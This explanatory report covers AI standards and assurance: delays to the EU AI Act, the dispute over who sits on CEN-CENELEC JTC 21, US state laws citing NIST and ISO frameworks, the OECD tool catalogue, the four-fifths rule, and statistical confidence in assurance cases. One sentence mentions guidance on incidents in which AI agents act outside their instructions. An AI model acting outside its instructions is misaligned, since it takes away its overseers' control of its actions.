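
The Commission had already told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It could write "common specifications", its own rules that can stand in for missing or deficient standards, but it wasn't planning to. It preferred to consider filling the gaps with guidance, and to revisit common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

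*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for listed uses such as recruitment to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. According to its preamble, the standards were late, as were the national authorities and bodies meant to supervise companies and check products, and these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline for hiring tools. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

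Companies had been asking for more time. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 companies about what the coming standards would cost them and whether they would be ready. The companies commonly expected to need about a year to put a single standard into practice, but the final texts were due much closer to the deadline than that. Smaller firms worried most about the expense, because they would need staff, outside advice and a good deal of management time. These forecasts are weak evidence of the eventual cost, because the standards were unfinished and the companies had an interest in lighter rules. The point about time is more convincing, because a vendor that designs its testing programme before a standard exists has to guess what it will require and may have to redo the work.

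The 2026 regulation is also meant to reduce the work of compliance. Microenterprises could already use a simplified approach to the required quality management system, and the regulation extends this option to all small and medium-sized companies. A ten-person vendor of hiring software may therefore not need the whole of EN 18286. The preamble also directs the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with the older product laws, so that a maker of AI-based medical devices, for example, would not have to test and document its products twice.

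The delay leaves applicants with less protection, because a vendor can sell the ranking tool in Europe for sixteen more months without assessing it under the Act's high-risk rules. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The delay also showed how much the Act depends on JTC 21, a committee the EU does not control. The committee's lateness helped to move a date that Parliament and the member states had set in law.

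### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. By the group's count, civil society made up 9% and academia 16%.

The Commission replied that industry did form the majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It had access to a list of more than 200 registered experts but no official figures on whom they represented. In a later reply, it cited a survey that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

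The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different groups of people at different times. Much also depends on who the independents are. A self-employed consultant might choose "independent" in a survey, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person as business. A list of members with their employers and clients would settle the matter, but CEN and CENELEC don't publish one. The list on their internal platform gives only the national standards body that nominated each expert. When the campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them.

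Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes, balanced membership and a requirement that consultants name their clients. It relied largely on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

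Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission had told the campaign group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies work. She thought this was hard to reconcile with the rulings.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It conceded almost nothing on openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the court's ruling does not reach drafts and minutes, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also argued that the rules for expert groups would not work in JTC 21, because experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest.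 That would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider and deprive the committee of the people who know how the systems work.

The last argument is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules wholesale. It doesn't answer the more modest demand that participants disclose whom they work for, since declaring an interest need not exclude anybody. The argument about drafts is legally coherent, but in practice the committee has made all its choices by the time the public has a right to see a standard. The public enquiry helps, but outsiders see a finished draft, not the options the experts discarded or who opposed those options. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the court had not yet decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and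 lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office led with this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision clears the Commission but gives the campaign group an official statement that the procedure should be more transparent, although the Ombudsman can't force anyone to act on it.

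Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a law to replace the regulation that governs its relations with the standards bodies. Parliament and the member states could add publication duties to the replacement.

### Whether a committee can settle questions of rights

Who sits on JTC 21 matters more because its work is not purely technical. Most people are content to let experts decide how to test the strength of a ladder, but the AI Act uses the same system of standards to protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out that nobody had previously used harmonised standards or the CE mark for this purpose.

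*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" for such decisions. The Ombudsman wrote in her opening letter that, because the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that help to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the two bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about the design and use of high-risk systems.

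In its defence, the Commission says it has brought in the missing expertise. Participants include ANEC, which represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation, the children's rights group 5Rights, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for some of this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for their work on standards of every kind. The Commission says civil society is far better represented here than in other product-safety work. But it concedes that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, and the environmental coalition ECOS seems to follow the AI work only from a distance.

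The underlying difficulty remains even with better representation. Suppose the ranking tool puts 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants in the top group. If JTC 21 set a maximum gap in the standard, it would be deciding what counts as discrimination, and under the Commission's own checklist, standards should not interpret the law. If it left the limit to each vendor, the standard would allow the arbitrary choices that the checklist is meant to prevent.

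A committee can reasonably decide how to measure the gap, which groups to compare, how many applications make a meaningful sample, and what the vendor must tell the employer about the result, because statisticians and engineers know more about these questions than judges do. Legislators and courts have better authority to decide how large a gap society should tolerate, and for what reasons. The two kinds of question overlap somewhat, since the choice of groups determines whose disadvantage becomes visible. If nobody on the committee thinks of carers, for example, a vendor can follow the standard fully and never discover how its tool affects people with career breaks.

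The presumption of conformity also has limits that protect applicants. It is rebuttable and covers only the AI Act requirements that the standard addresses. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim under other laws, and the court does not have to accept that a tool is fair just because its maker followed a European standard.

### Standards in American state laws

American states have attached legal consequences to AI standards more loosely. The legislature names a framework or a class of frameworks in the statute, and specifies what a company gains by following one or must disclose about it. No authority assesses and cites each standard.

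Texas makes compliance with standards part of a defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits companies from, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would plausibly qualify. The statute doesn't require a certificate, though a company might well use one as evidence.

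The defence gives the vendor of the ranking tool limited protection. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove the intent the act requires, so a tool that marks down career breaks by accident would probably not violate it. An applicant who sued under federal employment law could rely on a difference in outcomes, and the Texas defence would not help the vendor in that case.

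Colorado's legislature went further in its 2024 AI act, which covered "consequential decisions", expressly including employment. As passed, the act required employers that used high-risk systems to run a risk management programme. Whether the programme was reasonable depended partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that followed one of these, and that found and corrected its own violation, also had a defence against the attorney general. This was an unusually direct legal use of ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission had turned down. Businesses strongly opposed the act, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026 and continued to argue over its contents. A vendor or employer would need to check the current statute before relying on these provisions.

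California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, imposes disclosure duties on developers of frontier AI models, mainly those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't require any particular standard, but a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't cover the vendor of the ranking tool, but it may cover the company whose model the vendor builds on.

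The Texas defence follows the latest version of NIST's document, as did Colorado's 2024 text. This keeps the law current without a new vote, but it also lets a federal agency change what counts as good practice under state law by publishing a revision. In Europe, a revised standard has no legal effect until the Commission has assessed and cited it. This gives public authorities more control over what the law refers to, and it is a large part of why the vendor of a hiring tool can now follow a detailed American framework but has only one finished European standard.

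## Voluntary frameworks and repositories of good practice

A vendor of hiring software can already follow the American AI Risk Management Framework, published by NIST, which has no auditors and no certificate. According to NIST's roadmap for the framework, Congress directed NIST in a 2020 act to offer a voluntary resource to organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023. It wrote the framework for every sector and every use of AI, so the vendor has to work out for itself how to apply it to hiring.

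*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the American privacy group EPIC, briefly explains the framework's four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its AI policies and builds a culture that supports them. Under "map", it identifies the setting in which a system will run and the harm or good the system could do there. Under "measure", it assesses and quantifies the risks, and under "manage", it acts on them.

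The functions break down into smaller outcomes, of which Saxton (2026) counts 72 in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a page on a personal website. An organisation may choose the outcomes that suit it and take the functions in any order, although NIST expects most to start with govern and then map. A company that "uses the NIST framework" may therefore have worked through all 72 outcomes or only a few, and an employer can't tell which without asking.

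### One suggestion, from text to task

NIST suggests actions for each outcome in a companion called the Playbook. It invites organisations to borrow as many or as few of these suggestions as they like, and describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full.

The first outcome, Govern 1.1, is in Saxton's paraphrase that an organisation should understand, manage and document the legal requirements for its AI. EPIC condenses the suggested actions under Govern into five recommendations, and the first is to align the organisation's efforts with industry and legal standards. That is still too general to assign as a task. Someone at the vendor of the ranking tool first has to find out where its customers recruit, and can then write down which laws on discrimination, data protection and AI apply in each place, who at the company keeps track of each law, and when they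 will next review it.

For American customers, the list would include the rules on hiring procedures that favour one sex or ethnic group over another. This entry creates work under the other three functions. Under map, the vendor has to ask each customer how far down the ranking its recruiters read. Under measure, it has to calculate the shares of men and women ranked above that point each time it changes the model. Under manage, it has to decide in advance how large a gap will stop a release and who can stop it. For example, the test team might calculate the shares for the five largest customers before every release and send them to the head of product, who approves or holds the release.

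The vendor supplies nearly all of that detail. NIST adds a reminder to keep a record of the legal requirements, which may be useful to a ten-person company that has never thought to keep one. Another vendor could claim the same outcome with a one-page memo from its lawyer. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the vendor set the limits, but it does involve an auditor who asks to see the record.

### An ageing text and new work on agents

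NIST promises to update the Playbook about twice a year. As of July 2026, the latest entry in the *Playbook Audit Log* was from August 2023. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

The revision is partly political. According to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The effect on the guidance on bias depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. Deletions by NIST will not change vendors' duties under discrimination law, but vendors that relied on the framework as a reminder of those duties may get less help.

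Much of NIST's newer work concerns AI agents. The programme began in February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which sets three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. Identity matters because a database operator needs to know whose agent is requesting access and what its owner allows it to do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on NIST's blog in October, discusses how to design such checks. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two American security agencies, NSA and CISA, offers ten voluntary practices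 for preventing and handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. "Super intelligence" is the term these agencies now use for AI in general.

None of this is a standard that an auditor could check against. Schlenoff, who works on standardisation for the robotics society of the engineers' association IEEE, told an American standards conference in 2026 that "no consensus standards yet exist for agents". If the vendor adds an agent that writes to applicants and books interviews, it will have drafts, advice and private schemes such as AIUC-1 to guide it.

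### What the OECD checks before it lists a tool

A vendor that wants to measure bias can look for a method in a public catalogue. The OECD developed its catalogue from its 2021 framework for comparing such methods, and sorts the entries into technical, procedural and educational tools.

The catalogue accepts tools that people submit and automatically adds popular GitHub projects. Popularity means how many programmers have bookmarked or copied a project. OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the cut-off as the top 1% of projects in one paragraph and the top 10% in another. ChatGPT then fills in some of the categories, such as the tool's purpose and intended users, before a review.

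The OECD vets submissions to the catalogue but still calls the tools unvetted, and the catalogue's disclosures help to explain why. In them, the OECD says that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of what third parties submit. They ask contributors to do that themselves. An employer therefore can't safely rely on a tool or even on its description.

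Readers can infer little else from an entry. According to the disclosures, any opinions in it are the contributor's own, and it may contain errors and omissions. The OECD invites updates twice a year and removes entries not updated for two years. This should clear out abandoned projects, but a bad tool can stay listed as long as its maker keeps the entry current.

In late August 2026, the front page of the OECD's catalogue listed twenty entries. Several were plainly relevant, including a program for detecting and reducing bias and a handbook for border and police authorities that use high-risk AI. Others, such as Amazon's AI model Nova Premier and a program for spotting wasted water in Amazon's buildings, are hard to describe as tools for making AI trustworthy. The Australian government's AI platform appeared twice, once as a technical tool and once as an educational one.

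The most useful part of the catalogue for an employer would be its "use cases", in which people who have tried a tool report how it went. The front page doesn't show how many tools the catalogue holds or what share of them have a use case. For some entries, the only description comes from the tool's publisher. The OECD's entry for the *NIST AI RMF Playbook*, for example, repeats NIST's own wording.

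### Collections of cases, risks and training

The UK government built its portfolio of AI assurance techniques around case studies. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched it in June 2023 with techUK, a trade association. Kaye and Dixon (2023) point out in *Risky Analysis* that some of the products in it come from techUK's members. An employer can learn more from a case study than from a bare listing, because a case study describes how someone used a technique on a real system. But the government also wants the portfolio to increase demand for assurance services, and companies looking for customers will tend to submit cases that went well. Like the OECD, the government says that inclusion is not an endorsement.

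The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks, not ways to address them. A vendor writing an impact assessment could go through the list to check for overlooked kinds of harm. Toolmakers also refer to the repository, and one toolkit in the OECD catalogue maps its test results to it, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act.

The European Commission's repository of AI literacy practices contains examples of how organisations teach their staff about AI. An employer might borrow ideas from it to train the recruiters who read the ranked lists. Each example shows that an organisation runs a course, but the employer would have to find out separately whether the course made recruiters better at spotting a bad ranking.

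### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined more than 30 items, mainly from governments and international organisations. They found that 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool, broadly a means of "mapping, measuring, or managing" AI systems and their risks. They then checked these 18 for three methods that researchers had criticised: SHAP and LIME, which are meant to explain a model's results, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline.

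Seven of the 18 tools (39%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of the three. They came from Chile, India, the Inter-American Development Bank, the US Government Accountability Office, two Singapore agencies and the OECD. Kaye and Dixon counted the OECD's catalogue as one tool, although they found 15 affected entries in it. Twelve concerned SHAP, LIME or related methods, and the other three were fairness packages.

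The vendor of the ranking tool might use SHAP to tell an applicant why the tool ranked her fortieth. SHAP gives each input a number for its contribution to that result, so her warehouse experience might count for +0.9 and her career break for −0.2. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the credit for a result among the players. The numbers depend partly on which inputs the analyst treats as players. Another method, LIME, randomly varies the details of her application and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, so a second run on the same application can produce a different explanation. Both methods replace a complicated model with a simpler one, which can mislead people about what the original model did. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately explain the numbers.

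The 39% figure includes any governance tool that mentioned a faulty method, even if it did not recommend it. The US Government Accountability Office, for instance, named a fairness package called AI Fairness 360 only as an example of guidance that an agency might consider. The package includes several methods, and Kaye and Dixon traced one of them to the four-fifths rule. One of the Singapore documents they cite warns that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias". SHAP also has supporters, who think it useful if the analyst understands its limits. The eighteen tools are too few and too deliberately chosen to represent all such guidance, and some publishers may have changed theirs since 2023. The review does show that several public bodies passed on methods whose weaknesses researchers had already described in print.

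### The four-fifths rule outside its context

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the ranking tool puts 30% of men and 24% of women in the top group, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the tool passes. If it puts only 23% of women there, the ratio falls to about 0.77 and the tool fails.

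The rule has always been a rough first check. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may amount to adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the commission called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start and warned employers not to rely on it alone.

The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. Suppose one employer has ten male and ten female applicants, and the tool puts three men and two women in the top group. The ratio is 0.67, so the tool fails, even though selecting one more woman would have closed the gap. Another employer has 10,000 applicants of each sex, and the tool puts 3,000 men and 2,400 women in the top group. The tool passes, even though chance would almost never produce a gap of 600 people. The ratio also doesn't reflect how well qualified the applicants were. A human investigator can consider both factors, but a program that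 checks only the 80% threshold cannot.

Programmers have built that threshold into fairness software that people have used well beyond American hiring. Only one of the 18 tools in the review, guidance from Singapore's financial regulator, appeared to name the four-fifths rule. Others referred to packages that use it, such as Aequitas, BlackBoxAuditing and AI Fairness 360. Someone who installs one of these packages to check a bank's lending may never learn that the 80% threshold comes from a 1978 American hiring guideline, which has no particular authority over loans in Singapore.

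Even in American hiring, the ranking tool is hard to test, because a ranking by itself selects nobody. The vendor has to choose a cut-off, and the tool may pass for the top 200 names but fail for the top 20, which may be as far as the recruiters read. A vendor that chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can often find one that passes. The result also depends on the choice of groups. A tool can pass for women and for Black applicants and still disadvantage Black women, which researchers call "fairness gerrymandering".

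Some hiring vendors use the four-fifths rule. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants, three of which explicitly mentioned the rule. A reported pass gives an employer some information, but the employer also needs to know the cut-off, the number of applicants and the groups compared.

### What is known about use

Public procurement provides some of the clearest evidence that anyone acts on this kind of guidance. In 2022, Chile's procurement agency issued standard bidding terms for AI projects. They require agencies to evaluate a system's effects on equity and the metrics used to measure those effects. The detailed guidance leaves the choice of metric to the buyer, a sensible precaution against vendors choosing tests that favor their products. The terms also mention LIME as a possible explanation tool, so a method with known faults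 can end up in government contracts after appearing in general guidance. The World Privacy Forum later reported that officials in Chile were unsure how to weigh a vendor's price against criteria such as discriminatory impact.

References to the NIST framework are easier to find than evidence of its effects. Texas rewards companies for following one of the framework's companion documents, and other publishers match their own material to the framework. Saxton, for example, judged that a separate set of AI controls met 47 of the framework's 72 outcomes directly and the other 25 in part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended a NIST meeting on AI incidents in May. The framework is therefore a common point of reference, but a company can cite it without changing how it tests its product.

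The OECD's descriptions of the catalogue include no figures for visits or downloads. Its automated process relies on GitHub bookmarks and copies, which measure programmers' interest in a piece of software, but someone may copy a project and never run it. Organisations also don't have to tell NIST when they borrow from the Playbook. Without such records, nobody can say how many hiring vendors have used either resource, or whether those that did now sell fairer tools.

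### Whether open listing is a good idea

Open listing takes little time or effort, and it includes people whom formal standards work tends to leave out. EN 18286 took more than three years from request to citation. By contrast, the OECD can add a new test for AI agents without convening a committee, and accept tools from a Norwegian developer or a Colombian web team as readily as from Amazon.

Checking every tool properly would also be difficult. A fairness measure that suits American hiring may be wrong for lending in Singapore, so the OECD would have to approve each measure separately for each use and repeat the work after every update. The resulting catalogue would be small and soon out of date, and users might trust it more than they should.

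Buyers may already trust the open catalogue too much. The page has the OECD's name at the top and the disclaimer at the bottom. A vendor can truthfully write "listed in the OECD catalogue" in a tender, and employers with no specialists, who most need outside advice, are the least likely to know how little that means. How often buyers make this mistake is unknown. In the survey of SHAP users, some data scientists trusted the tools because they were popular, even when they didn't understand them. A catalogue that selects software by popularity is likely to reinforce this tendency.

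Better labels would deal with much of the problem while keeping the advantages of open listing. Kaye and Dixon want every tool to be listed with its developer, release date, any validation results, suitable and unsuitable uses, and funders. Submitters could supply most of this themselves, so it would mean little work for the OECD, and an empty "validation" field would be a clearer warning to buyers than a general disclaimer. For the fairness packages, it would help to add that the 80% threshold comes from American hiring guidelines.

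## How an assurance case is built and checked

A vendor that runs a bias measure from a catalogue still has to explain what the result proves about its tool. In an assurance case, the vendor gives that explanation in enough detail for someone else to find any mistakes in it.

### The parts of a case

A case starts from a top claim, a statement about the system that could turn out to be true or false. For the ranking tool, the top claim might be that version 4.2 ranks applicants for the employer's warehouse jobs fairly enough to set the order in which recruiters read their applications. "We are committed to fair hiring" would not work as a top claim, because no test result could count against it.

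The context defines the terms of the claim, including the version, the vacancies, the country and what counts as "fairly enough". Suppose the vendor and the employer borrow a limit from the four-fifths rule, so that women must reach the top group at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men. They also agree that a career break should hardly ever push anyone far down the list. Stating the limit lets a critic who thinks 0.8 is too lax challenge it directly.

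Nobody can test the top claim directly, so the vendor divides it into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each:

1. Women reach the top group at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men. The evidence is a count from 400 past applications.
2. A two-year career break, with the rest of the CV unchanged, costs an applicant more than ten places in fewer than 1% of cases. The evidence is a test with 300 pairs of CVs.
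3. Recruiters also read the applications below the top group, so a low rank delays a reading but doesn't prevent it. The evidence is the employer's log of opened applications.
4. The vendor repeats the tests before it sends the employer a new version. The evidence is its release records.

The vendor must also explain why the top claim follows if all four sub-claims are true. Here it follows only if the list covers every way the tool could treat applicants unfairly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call such a condition a side-claim. It needs support just as the sub-claims do, and it is often the source of problems. The list above leaves out ethnicity, age and disability, so the side-claim is false.

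A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a complaint from an applicant who fell sixty places because of a career break. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as the possibility that the 400 applications went through version 4.1. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference drawn from the evidence. The employer's log may accurately show that recruiters opened the low-ranked applications, but that doesn't establish that they read them.

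### Two ways of drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, with the top claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations are common. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), according to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?*, the writer breaks goals down into sub-goals until the available evidence can support each one directly. Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. The two use different words for much the same things:

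| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to support | Goal | Claim | Version 4.2 ranks applicants fairly enough |
| Meaning and scope | Context | Text attached to the claim | Warehouse jobs in one country |
| Reason for a step | Strategy | Argument | Consider each way the ranking could be unfair |
| Support from outside the argument | Solution | Evidence | The test with 300 pairs of CVs |

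GSN also has a symbol for an assumption, which Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for drawing software, describes as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". If the employer refused to share its log, the vendor could mark the sub-claim about recruiters as an assumption, and readers would see that nobody had checked it. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) reports that version 3 changed the notation for challenges to an argument, so a reviewer can put a defeater on the same diagram.

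The Safety Critical Systems Club says GSN helps developers, assessors and authorities understand an argument and agree on it sooner, though it gives no figures. A diagram can also make a weak argument look tidy. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument element as optional where the reasoning is straightforward or familiar to the readers. A vendor could therefore link "count of 400 applications" directly to "the tool is fair" without explaining how the count supports the claim.

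### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield, of Adelard, and Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI International, proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In most assurance cases, according to *CoDefeater* (2024), the sub-claims support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want a guarantee, so if all the sub-claims and the side-claim could be true while the parent claim was false, they conclude that the step is a fallacy or that a sub-claim is missing.

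They allow only five kinds of step, to make gaps easier to spot. In the ranking case, the vendor uses *concretion* when it turns "fairly enough" into specific limits, and *decomposition* when it splits the top claim into four. *Calculation* derives one value from others, such as the ratio from the two groups' rates. *Evidence incorporation* attaches a test report to a claim about what the test measured. *Substitution* replaces one claim with another, typically a claim about the test with a claim about the tool.

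The last two steps separate "something measured" from "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Inspectors counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselages of returning aircraft and 1.11 on the engines. Adding armour to the fuselage because of these counts would have been a mistake, since planes with badly damaged engines had crashed and were never inspected. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were no holes. A hiring vendor can make the same mistake if it checks its scores against the later performance of the people its customers hired. Good applicants whom the tool ranked lowest weren't hired, so they don't appear in the data.

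Under Assurance 2.0, once a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, the claim counts as unsupported until someone addresses the defeater. The vendor can show that the defeater is wrong, change the tool or the argument, or accept the problem as a residual doubt if the risk is small. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby want someone to keep count. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code may be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

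Work on an assurance case can stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that the people responsible have considered every credible objection and are confident that no remaining objection would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and it depends on who looked for objections.

### What the fairness count shows

The vendor counted past applications and found that the tool put 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women in the top group, a ratio of 0.80, which just meets the limit. But the sub-claim is about future applicants, and another 400 people would have produced a somewhat different ratio.

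Statisticians usually estimate how different by taking the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/48 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.166.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 1.11. The data are compatible with anything from a tool that puts women in the top group at little more than half the rate of men to one that slightly favours women.

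Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They take one such measure from the wartime codebreakers Good and Turing:

log [P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if it is false)].

A weight of zero means that the evidence doesn't help to decide between two possibilities. A tool that treated men and women exactly alike would produce the vendor's figures about as often as a tool with a true ratio of 0.64, which would clearly break the limit. The count of 400 applications therefore has a weight of roughly zero in deciding between them.

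A larger sample of 2,000 applicants of each sex, with the same rates, would narrow the interval to between 0.72 and 0.89. This would be good evidence that women do worse, but it wouldn't show whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. Even if the vendor observed a ratio of 0.90, with 30% of the men in the top group, it would need about 1,400 applicants of each sex for the whole interval to lie above 0.8. One warehouse may not attract that many. The vendor could pool data from several customers, but it would then have to argue that their applicants and vacancies are similar enough to combine.

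### What a clean test shows

For the sub-claim about career breaks, the vendor submits 300 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a two-year gap. The gap never lowers a CV's ranking by more than ten places. If the tool failed this test in 1% of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and the vendor would have missed its target.

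The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the vendor made all 300 pairs from ten basic CVs by changing names and dates, it may have learnt little more than it would have from ten trials, and ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The result also applies only to CVs like those in the test. It doesn't cover a six-year gap, an applicant who explains the gap in a cover letter, or an office job. A failure rate just under 1% could still affect nearly 100 of every 10,000 applicants with a career break.

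Testing alone would take too long to show that the most dangerous systems are safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a critical failure in an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and that demonstrating this by testing a single aircraft would take around 115,000 years. Without other information, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. Engineers therefore establish before testing that the system probably has no critical faults. If they have good grounds for 95% confidence in this, a test without failures lets them predict failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test lasted. Those grounds come from knowing how the system works and how it was built, and this knowledge is harder to get for a tool that learnt its rules from old hiring records.

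### How doubt adds up

Suppose the vendor adds the missing groups of applicants to its list and collects better evidence. An expert is now 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims and in the side-claim that the list is complete. The top claim depends on all five being true. If they are independent, the probability of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The five claims may well not be independent, since a careless vendor could get several of them wrong for the same reason. The expert can still work out a minimum probability that all five are true. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so these chances add up to 25% and the probability that all five are true is 75%. If the claims could only be false together, it would be 95%.

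With twenty claims at 95% each, the figure for independent claims falls to 36% and the guaranteed minimum to zero, so a thorough case scores worse than a skimpy one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, under either rule, deleting a branch of the argument raises the calculated confidence in the top claim. The deletion ought to leave a gap in the reasoning, but someone who looks only at the final percentage won't notice it.

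### Whether such figures mean anything

In a later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stopped recommending either rule for general use, because the right calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. Two different tests of the same property can support each other. If one gives 95% confidence and the other 90%, and they would miss different problems, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

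Multiplying the confidences is still correct when each step depends on the one before. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) gives an example. To take a dangerous AI function offline within a week, a developer had to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and then remove the system. With confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, confidence in the whole chain is about 22%.

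When sub-claims cover separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby now average the confidence in them, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk, and multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim. An expert who viewed the ranking case this way would get 95% × 95%, or about 90%, instead of 77%, from the same evidence and opinions. The 77% is the chance that every claim is true, while the 90% is closer to the share of the original worries that the evidence has removed. An employer who saw only one figure could easily mistake it for the other.

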